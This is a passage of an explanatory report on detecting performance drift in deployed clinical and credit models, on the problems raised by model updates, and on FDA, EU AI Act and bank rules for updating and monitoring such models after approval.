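The bank then recalculates the earlier KS statistic with today's mix of products, and then with today's distribution of inputs. If either step explains enough of the fall, the investigation stops. Any remaining fall suggests a fault in the model. Following a fixed order makes reviews consistent. But even if the product mix explains the whole fall, the bank still ranks its current borrowers less well than it ranked earlier ones. Wang suggests responses for that case, such as separate approval thresholds for each product. The evidence for the framework comes only from simulations.

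### What the division assumes

The analyst estimates the error rate under a new mix by reweighting old records. In the hospital example, each older patient from the first year counts as 1.4 patients (0.7/0.5) and each younger one as 0.6. This works only if the old data include every kind of patient the hospital now treats. If the hospital has opened a children's ward, reweighting adult records cannot show how the model would have performed on children in the first year.

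Broad groups can also hide the cause of a change in the error rate. The rate among older patients may have risen because a treatment changed (concept drift) or because the patients in that group are now older on average (covariate shift). With labels from both periods, the analyst can train one classifier to distinguish old records from new using only the inputs, and another using both inputs and outcomes. If adding the outcomes improves the classification, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) develops a measure from two classifiers. In its comparison of ten measures, only this one and a closely related one cleanly separated concept drift from covariate shift.

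Tracing a rise in error to particular variables requires causal knowledge. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the Shapley value to the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the distribution of ages and the distribution of vital signs at each age. They show that a model's loss can rise by exactly the same amount whether the outcome causes the input or the input causes the outcome. For example, if an infection spreads and causes fever in more patients, the rise comes entirely from the outcome, infection. If more patients smoke and more of them develop lung disease as a result, the rise comes entirely from the input, smoking.

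Records alone generally cannot show what causes what, so experts have to supply a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph and that the mechanisms change independently, and few hospitals could be sure that all these conditions hold.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from the data of four hospitals in the American Midwest to create a known shift. They trained a model on the remaining data to predict death in intensive care, then applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score worsened by 0.037, and the method attributed 29.5% of this to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the performance loss by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the combined data from both regions. The test shows that the method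 can help identify a useful remedy, but it doesn't confirm the 29.5% figure because the true share was unknown.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes a more direct check by shifting the suspected inputs back to their old distribution and seeing whether performance recovers by the predicted amount.

### Finding the affected patients without a causal graph

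*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the causal graph with a series of statistical tests. The hospital first chooses the smallest group size and the smallest loss of accuracy that it cares about. The method then tests whether covariate shift or a changed relation between inputs and outcomes has caused a loss at least that large in any group of at least that size. If so, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the loss.

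The researchers applied a readmission model from an academic hospital to patients at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. For both kinds of shift, the leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits. This suggested that the hospitals defined this variable differently, and the researchers found that they had extracted it from their records in different ways. Retraining the model might have hidden this fault without fixing it. Once the researchers corrected the fault, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

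A variable remains on the list of possible explanations unless the data rule it out. With few patients, the data can rule out very little, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small. Someone who knows how the hospital records its data still has to check each variable that remains.

The method can also help target an update. In a second case, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted whether people in Louisiana had public health insurance. Updating it only for the affected group, using demographic variables, gave an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it for everyone and 0.692 for leaving it unchanged. The difference between the two updates is within the margin of error. Retraining for everyone seemed to make the model worse for some people, although the estimates for that group were very imprecise.

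### Monitoring the explanations of predictions

All these methods need recent labels. Without them, a hospital can still check whether the model is using its inputs differently. SHAP, a widely used technique, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. It takes the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 30%. The model adds 1.5 percentage points for each breath per minute, the average breathing rate is 18, and this patient's is 26, so breathing contributes 8 × 1.5 = 12 points. If blood pressure contributes 5 points and age 3, the three contributions add up to the 20-point difference. In a model that isn't a simple sum, breathing's contribution also depends on the other inputs, and software must estimate it by running the model many times or by using the model's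 internal structure.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) calculate SHAP values for every case in two periods and train a classifier to tell the periods apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the explanations have not noticeably changed. If they have changed, the classifier's weights indicate which inputs are responsible. An input that the model ignores always has a SHAP value of zero, so a shift in that input causes no alarm. The method can also detect changes that cancel out in the predictions, as when one risk factor becomes more common and another becomes rarer.

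In one experiment, a model predicted the product of two inputs. The inputs were unrelated in the original data but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, while the distribution of each input stayed the same. With 50,000 cases per period, KS tests on the separate inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the SHAP values did detect a change, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

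The experiment shows that explanations can reveal a change in how inputs combine, but a simpler monitor would probably have found it too. When a model multiplies two inputs that both average zero, each input's SHAP value is half the prediction, so the predictions must have shifted as well. In a related experiment, the researchers increased the correlation between two inputs step by step. The explanation monitor's readings tracked the increase with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 for two monitors that used only the predictions.

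In another experiment, the researchers trained income models on data from white Americans and then added a growing share of people from a group the models had never seen. The explanation monitor's readings had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, compared with 0.99 for KS tests on the inputs. The monitor was therefore no better than the KS tests at measuring the shift, though it could still show which inputs mattered to the model. For the same kind of shift, its AUROC also ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the combination of predictive model and classifier, so a hospital could not copy another hospital's alarm level.

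Pure concept drift does not change the explanations, because a locked model produces the same SHAP values for the same inputs. Once new labels arrive, the hospital can train a second model on them and compare its explanations with those of the first. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) also discusses the reliability of the explanations as a limitation. *ShapShift* (2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction to changes in how common particular subgroups are. This may be easier to act on than a change in SHAP values, but like SHAP values, it explains the predictions and not the errors.

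### When patients and data faults produce the same shift

An explanation method may correctly identify the input that changed without showing whether the people changed or only their records did. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to match customers with their listening history and enters zero, in which case their risk of cancelling has not changed.

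The researchers compared two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score without new labels. Reweighting assumes the customers have changed, so it gives more weight to inactive customers in the older, labelled data. Matching assumes only the way data is recorded has changed, so it pairs each new record with an old one and reuses its label. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true score.

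| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening data failed to load for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, and otherwise did worse than assuming nothing had changed. It was impossible to tell from the input data which method to use.

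Leest and colleagues use the software's own logs, which record events such as failed matches and late updates. They reproduce the observed fault in older records with known outcomes, for example by setting listening to zero in the same share of records. They also reweight these records to resemble the current customers, using only data that the fault did not affect. Running the model on the altered records gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again on the reweighted records without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

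In tests on customer cancellations with missing data, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate across 15 datasets, but assuming no change in F1 worked better for loan defaults with missing data.

The researchers also followed the cancellation model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults. In week 6, customer profiles failed to load for many records, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was correcting the currency units, but a test that ignored the change in customers predicted that this would do slight harm. The hospital example has the same problem, because a test on last year's mix would estimate the gain from a repair at 2.5 points instead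 of 3.5.

The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled for unknown reasons. Most of the experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault correctly. The estimates became less accurate when four faults occurred at once and some of them went unidentified.

Many monitoring systems lack the information that such tests need. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use information from outside the model, such as records of data processing, known causal relations and external events. In its example, younger people's visits to a shopping site suddenly drop. If an advertising campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger customers away, the model should be retrained, and if a change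 in the data format has corrupted the counts, the data feed should be repaired. Engineers can identify the cause by comparing the alert with marketing calendars, error logs and market news, but they often keep such knowledge in chat messages or personal notes.

A hospital could keep a dated log of new scanners, laboratory tests, treatment guidelines and software releases. When an alarm goes off, staff could check what changed just before it. A matching date would suggest a cause but not prove it, because several changes may happen in the same week.

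### Update opacity

Sometimes the model itself has changed. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same inputs. This differs from the ordinary opacity of complex models, where users cannot tell how a single version reaches its output.

Hatherley argues that updating a model creates two problems for doctors. When two versions disagree, the doctor has to decide which to trust, and a tired doctor may assume the latest version is right. Doctors also learn from experience in which cases a model tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date without their noticing.

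One objection is that this is a double standard, because advice from human experts and clinical guidelines also changes, often without explanation. Hatherley accepts that these changes can cause harm too, and cites the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind and usually affects fewer decisions than a widely used model. This reply is less convincing for guidelines, which also affect large numbers of patients, although the bodies that issue them can publish their reasons.

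Some experimental evidence supports the concern about outdated knowledge. Hatherley reports that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that updates disrupted people's understanding of when to rely on a model, and that the joint accuracy of person and model dropped sharply, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved.

Updating a model can make it more accurate but make the decisions of the doctor using it less accurate. Suppose a model is right for all patients except the 10% with kidney disease, for whom it is always wrong. A doctor has learned to overrule it for these patients and is right about 80% of them, so together they are right for 90% + 8% = 98% of patients. An update corrects the model for kidney disease but makes it wrong for another 5% of patients, those taking steroids. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. But the doctor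 still overrules it for kidney patients and still trusts it for patients on steroids, so their joint accuracy falls to 93%. If the doctor learns the new pattern and is again right about 80% of the patients for whom the model fails, joint accuracy rises to 99%.

### Three remedies for update opacity

Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations of why the old version gave one diagnosis and the new version another. SHAP can already provide a rough form of this when, for example, the old version predicts a risk of 18% for a patient and the new version predicts 31% from the same readings.

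| Part of the prediction | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Breathing rate | +5 | +14 | +9 |
| Age | +3 | +5 | +2 |
| Total | 18 | 31 | +13 |

The doctor can see that the new version gives fast breathing much more weight, but the table does not show what in the training data caused the change, or which prediction is closer to the patient's true risk. Hatherley warns that such explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, and that they may make doctors overconfident or give them too much to read.

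Developers could issue an "update card" with each version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley doubts that such general information would help with a particular patient, and notes that developers often neglect their documentation. In the kidney example, however, a card could help a great deal if it listed the model's improvement for patients with kidney disease and its new unreliability for those on steroids. The developer would first have to find these changes by comparing both versions' errors on the same labelled patients. Cards also become impractical if updates are frequent. Cursor's Composer, with a new version about every five hours, would need almost five cards a day.

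**Updates that preserve correct answers.** Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the kidney example, the old version was right for 90% of patients and both versions are right for 85%, so compatibility is 85/90, or 94%. A developer could instead choose an update that makes no new errors but corrects only 30% of the kidney cases.

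| Version | Model accuracy | Compatibility | Doctor and model at first | After the doctor adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | – | 98% | 98% |
| Unrestricted update | 95% | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| Fully compatible update | 93% | 100% | 98% | 98.6% |

The compatible update avoids the temporary drop but gives up some of the eventual improvement. It would be the better choice if updates were so frequent that doctors never had time to adapt.

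Bansal's score depends on a threshold for turning risks into yes-or-no answers. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a version for models that rank patients. This score uses pairs in which one patient had the outcome and the other did not. Of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new model also ranks correctly. A good AUROC does not guarantee a high score. If the old model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the new one 0.85, the score could in principle be as low as (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 81%.

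Ötles and colleagues added a penalty for lost compatibility to the training loss and tested it on models that predict death in hospital, using data from 8,577 intensive-care patients. With one choice of settings, compatibility rose from 94.7% to 96.6%, so the update got 3.4% of previously correct pairs wrong instead of 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.009 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher. The penalty may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but the study does not rule out a noticeable loss. They did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with the more compatible models.

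Both scores need correct labels. Hatherley points out that sepsis has no universally agreed definition, so developers may disagree about which old answers were right. Treatment prompted by the old version can also change the outcomes. An average score can hide the kind of failure that matters in the kidney example, where the 94% gives no information about steroids. *TRACE* (2026) has a similar limitation. It puts an upper limit on how much replacing a model can change the average risk on the original population, partly by measuring how far the two versions' outputs differ. A small average change could still include a large change for a few patients.

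Hatherley thinks that, until better remedies exist, the best solution may often be a model simple enough for users to follow, such as a small decision tree. Such a model may be less accurate, although researchers dispute how often. But if it helps doctors notice what an update has changed, the doctor and model may still do better together.

### Explanations and evidence of safety

An explanation of one output describes how the model reached it but does not show that the output is correct, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline whether or not the prediction is right.

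Explanations can make errors harder to notice. Hatherley cites studies where explanation methods produced plausible results for untrained models and where people became overconfident after seeing explanations. In some cases, people using a model with explanations performed worse than people using the model alone.

To show that a system remains safe, a hospital needs results from many patients. These include error rates on recent, correctly labelled cases, overall and in the groups most at risk, adjusted for the effects of treatment. Such results can justify continuing to use the system even if nobody can explain its individual predictions. But they do not help a doctor tell which of two conflicting outputs for the same readings is right.

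Testing the model alone also misses the temporary drop in the kidney example, where the update passes because its accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. To detect the drop, the hospital could have doctors who are used to the old version assess past cases with the new one, then compare their decisions with the known outcomes. That would be feasible for a yearly update, but a continuously updated model could change again before the doctors finished.

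## Rules on updating and monitoring after approval

A regulator that has reviewed one version of a model knows little about the next. It could review every significant update separately, but hospitals might then spend months using an outdated version. The alternative, which US and EU law both allow, is to approve in advance a procedure that sets out which changes the developer may make, how the developer must test them, and which results would rule a change out.

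Only some of the rules on updating and monitoring are binding. In the United States, Congress has written advance approval of changes into law. Companies may depart from the FDA's guidance on how to get that approval, and the FDA only asks questions in its 2026 paper on generative AI. The EU AI Act is binding, although the European Commission has proposed postponing parts of it. Bank supervisors in the US and the UK rely mostly on guidance.

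### The FDA's change-control plan

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A company that wants to make a significant change normally has to apply again. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lifts this requirement for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already approved, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, before the law provided for them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

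Predetermined change control plans are optional. The FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and it issued the current version of that guidance in August 2025. These recommendations aren't binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company can skip a new application only if it follows the plan.

A plan has three parts. The first lists each change the company intends to make. In a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff described three kinds of change that are generally suitable:

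- retraining the model to improve its performance, with new data of the same type from the same patient population
- accepting new sources of an existing input or, within limits, new types of input
- adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once the company has enough data on them

The company also states whether a person or the software will make each update, and whether all sites will receive the same version. The FDA advises listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

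The second part is the test protocol, which describes, for each listed change, how the company will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The company must set the pass mark in advance. For example, a plan for the ward model might allow yearly retraining if the new version detects at least 50% of deteriorations with a specificity of at least 97% on recent cases not used to train it.

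The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the unmodified device. It also covers how a change to one function could affect the rest of the device.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the company can release it without a new application and records the change in its own files. The company then wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not mention this change, which could affect safety, so the company has to apply again.

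Other changes also fall outside a plan. The device must keep its intended use, so the maker of the ward model could not use a plan to turn it into a tool for diagnosing cancer. If a listed change fails its test, the plan no longer covers it, and the company will probably need to submit a new application. Minor changes that never required an application do not belong in a plan. A plan is authorised for one version of the device, so a company that makes a significant change outside the plan has to get the plan authorised again.

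The FDA recommends that the company update the device's labelling after each change, with a summary of current performance, a description of the data and an explanation of how users will learn of the change. Such labelling is similar to the update card that Hatherley discusses and, like the card, may not help much with a particular patient.

### Devices that learn during use

US rules do not forbid continuous updating. The guidance explicitly covers what the FDA calls "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. At the webinar, staff said that automatic changes add complexity and suggested that companies define how far such updates may go.

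The guidance covers devices that update continuously during use, but neither it nor the FDA's public list of AI devices establishes that any authorised device does so. The examples in the guidance are only illustrations. The list, which had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, identifies each product and its maker but does not record how the product is updated. The public summary of the FDA's decision on a particular device might show whether it updates continuously, since the FDA recommends that the summary describe the changes in the plan.

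A device that learned from every patient would have trouble meeting the FDA's recommendations. Each new version would have to pass testing before it reached patients, and testing would need labelled cases, which can arrive months late. An authorised device with automatic updates would probably hold back each update until it had passed, so it would work more like a device updated at frequent intervals than one that learns from one patient at a time.

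### How small losses add up

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, and a regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. The first update may lower accuracy to 89%, the second to 88%, and the tenth to 80%. Every update meets the rule, but together they double the error rate from 10% to 20%.

Drug researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a small margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse, which researchers call bio-creep.

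The choice of comparison determines how much quality a model can lose.

| Each update is compared with | Lowest accuracy allowed after ten updates | Lowest accuracy allowed if the first update had raised it to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 80% | 86% |
| The original version | 89% | 89% |
| The best version so far | 89% | 94% |

Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to one point. But if the first update is a large improvement, later ones can undo it without breaking the rule. Comparing with the best version so far avoids this, although that version may have scored best partly by luck.

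Chance also affects each decision. If the regulator looks only at the measured loss, an update that is really one point worse has about a 50% chance of passing, because the measured loss is as likely to fall below one point as above it. If the regulator instead required 95% confidence that the loss is smaller than one point, the same update would pass only 5% of the time. But if a company proposed ten such updates, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

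This stricter rule needs a lot of data. Suppose the old and new versions are equally accurate, but for 5% of patients one is right and the other wrong. The company would need about 3,100 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of passing. A hospital with 70 labelled cases a day would collect them in about six weeks, but a clinic with seven a week would take more than eight years. Smaller losses can still accumulate. With 3,100 cases, an update that is half a percentage point worse passes about a third of the time. If the company proposed 30 such updates and compared each with the latest approved version, about ten would pass and accuracy would fall by about five points.

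Feng, Emerson and Simon analysed the problem in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They treated the approval of updates as an open-ended series of statistical tests and simulated several automatic approval policies. Bio-creep regularly occurred under simple policies that did not control the rate of wrong approvals over the whole series.

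They then designed two policies that do control it. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits both the share of approvals that are bad and the share of bad versions among those used as benchmarks for later updates. Both policies use three statistical techniques. Alpha-investing gives the series of tests a limited allowance for error. Each test uses part of the allowance, and a successful test restores some of it. Group-sequential testing lets the developer check a proposed update several times as data arrive, without raising the chance of a wrong approval. Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in a fixed order, so an update has to pass one before it is tested on the next.

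In the simulations, these policies limited bad approvals and still approved most of the useful updates that the simple policies would have. But the guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of data stay the same. In a hospital where they change, a year-to-year fall in accuracy may be unrelated to the update. The company can isolate the update's effect by running the original and updated versions on the same recent patients, so it has to keep the original version working. If staff have acted on the original version's alerts, those patients' outcomes will also need the corrections described earlier.

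The impact assessment in the FDA's plan guards against bio-creep by comparing every version with the unmodified device. US law adds a second safeguard for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. In this route, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If that older device has a change-control plan, the law requires the company to compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

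However, the version used for comparison can change. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as saying that once a company has obtained a new clearance for a device that includes the planned changes, the modified device can serve as the comparison for later ones. Because the FDA reviews each clearance, a long decline in accuracy is less likely than under an automatic rule. But a reviewer who looks only at the latest comparison could still miss a series of small losses. Reporting the first version's accuracy in every new application would be a simple remedy.

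### Generative devices and other companies' models

A generative device produces text or other open-ended output. Its maker often builds it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another company. That company can change the foundation model at any time, so the device may behave differently even if its maker has not changed it.

In August 2026, the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on this and related problems. Comments closed on 19 October. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

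The FDA would assess the finished device as people use it, not the foundation model alone. It suggests testing the device somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first with standard benchmarks and then in more realistic settings, such as shadow deployment (the silent running described earlier). The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

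The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a foundation model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates, or to keep an old version available while the device maker tests the new one. The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device makers could then refer to the file, with the supplier's permission, without seeing its contents. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes, as the FDA does, that suppliers have little incentive to disclose anything.

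The same consultancy had earlier asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to detect an unannounced change. Suppose the maker runs the same 500 cases every night and the device normally gets 25 wrong. If an update doubled the error rate, the next run would have about 50 errors, far more than chance would explain. If the rate rose from 5% to 6%, the run would have about 30 errors, which could easily be chance because a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. A fixed set of cases also cannot reveal new problems with patients or questions it doesn't include. To find those, the maker would have to check samples of real use.

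It is unclear how soon any of this will matter for devices on the market. A US health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative ones. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that includes a narrow language-model function supervised by clinicians. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative device, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

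### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The most contested idea in the discussion paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before approval if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The suggested monitoring includes repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

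Suppose a company tests a device on 200 cases before approval and finds 10 serious errors. The observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. With 2,000 cases and 100 errors, the range would be about 4% to 6%. Under the proposed trade, the company could release the device after the first 200 cases and collect the other 1,800 while the device is in use. If clinicians reviewed 50 cases a week, this would take 36 weeks. Patients would get the device earlier, but if its true error rate were 9%, many of them would be exposed to the errors before anyone knew.

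Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one population, often months before release, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells regulatory services to makers of such devices, so it has an interest in a cheaper route to market. But it is right about the limits of testing a system at a single point in time, as EuroSCORE and the VA algorithm showed.

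The argument depends on the monitoring taking place, and as noted earlier, few AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but says they do not always do so. The UK, the EU and the US have all moved more oversight of medical AI into real-world use. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that this could benefit patients and developers, but only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

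The legal basis is also uncertain. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the monitoring ideas may require new powers, while the proposals for testing before approval seem to fit existing ones. Current quality rules require a company to re-verify a device after a design change, but a generative device can get worse without one. Lenz also points out that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier general guidance on medical devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Another objection is that the paper discusses how to test a device against set criteria but not how the maker should derive those criteria for open-ended output.

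Business groups worry more about unpredictable requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the general approach but says the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on its risk scale. If a small difference in classification brought much heavier requirements, companies might design their products to fall just below the cutoff instead of making them safer. The Chamber wants the FDA to publish worked examples and to increase its requirements gradually with risk, including those that apply after release. It also objects to treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it directly.

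Responsibility for monitoring remains unsettled. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper would make the manufacturer responsible, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role. The FDA asks how to divide the work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds professional societies and standards bodies as possible participants. Dividing the work could assign monitoring to those who hold the data, but it could also lead each party to assume that another is doing it.

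### Measuring performance in American hospitals

The FDA has begun to look for ways to track AI devices of all kinds after release. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure their performance in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress later gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of the agency's 2026 budget to report whether it needs new powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. Some groups say its existing powers are enough.

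In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). The method is meant to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them, and ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build it. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the value of the contract or the names of any hospitals.

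ECRI has also begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices. Incident reports and performance tracking find different faults. A clinician may report an obviously wrong output, but nobody working on a single ward is likely to notice that sensitivity has fallen from 52% to 45%. Mayo Clinic found out why an algorithm kept failing on the new scanners only when the annual review put the individual failure reports together.

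Schabacker also advised that, before buying a device, hospitals decide who may override it, suspend it and put it back into use. He doubted that having a clinician check the output is enough protection, because a hospital cannot tell from a glance at an X-ray how often the clinician would catch a serious error.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law. Three of the Act's articles deal directly with updating and monitoring.

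Article 15 covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" or reduce it as far as possible. The provider must also address any loops that remain. The Act does not specify how to measure a loop or how weak it has to be.

It is unclear whether Article 15 covers all the loops described earlier. It seems to cover a bank that lends only to applicants its model approves and lets the model keep learning from their repayments. It is less clear whether it covers a locked model that its developer retrains every year on outcomes the model has influenced, because the loop is the same but each version stops learning once it is released.

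Under Article 43, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that its system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

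This resembles the FDA's plan, but the article doesn't set out a test protocol or require a comparison with the original version. How the ten-point loss is treated would therefore depend on what the provider had written down and on the Act's general requirement for appropriate accuracy. Also, an outsider doesn't always review the planned changes. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. For a medical device that falls under the Act's high-risk rules, an independent body carries out the assessment that EU device law already requires.

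Article 72 requires the provider to have a documented plan for post-market monitoring and to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems, which Vaid and colleagues' simulation showed to be a concern in hospitals. Makers of medical devices can build these duties into the monitoring that device law already requires, and banks can build them into their existing internal controls. Under Article 26, users of high-risk systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems.

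Under the EU AI Act's original text, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. It also proposed replacing a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance. Whether a lender already has to comply therefore depends on the amendment's final form. The proposal did not change the substance of the rules on feedback loops and planned changes.

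### Bank model-risk guidance

US bank supervisors usually expect a bank to check its own models, and they may examine how well it does so. The bank does not need a regulator's approval for each new version of an ordinary credit-scoring model.

From 2011, the main US document was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

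The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI but not generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask banks about their use of these systems.

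Within that scope, the advice resembles the methods in earlier sections. A bank should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when its products, customers or market conditions change. It should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes ("outcomes analysis" in the guidance). If results persistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The amount of checking should depend on the model's complexity and how much the bank relies on it.

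Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may sometimes use a model before validating it. The bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The FDA is considering a similar tradeoff for generative devices, but in banking the bank makes the decision itself.

Banks often buy models and may not get the code, data or method. The agencies still expect them to understand how such a model works, monitor it and analyse its outcomes. A bank can do some of this without the code, because it knows which borrowers repaid. But outcomes analysis covers only the people who got loans, so it would not reveal that a model wrongly rejects a whole group.

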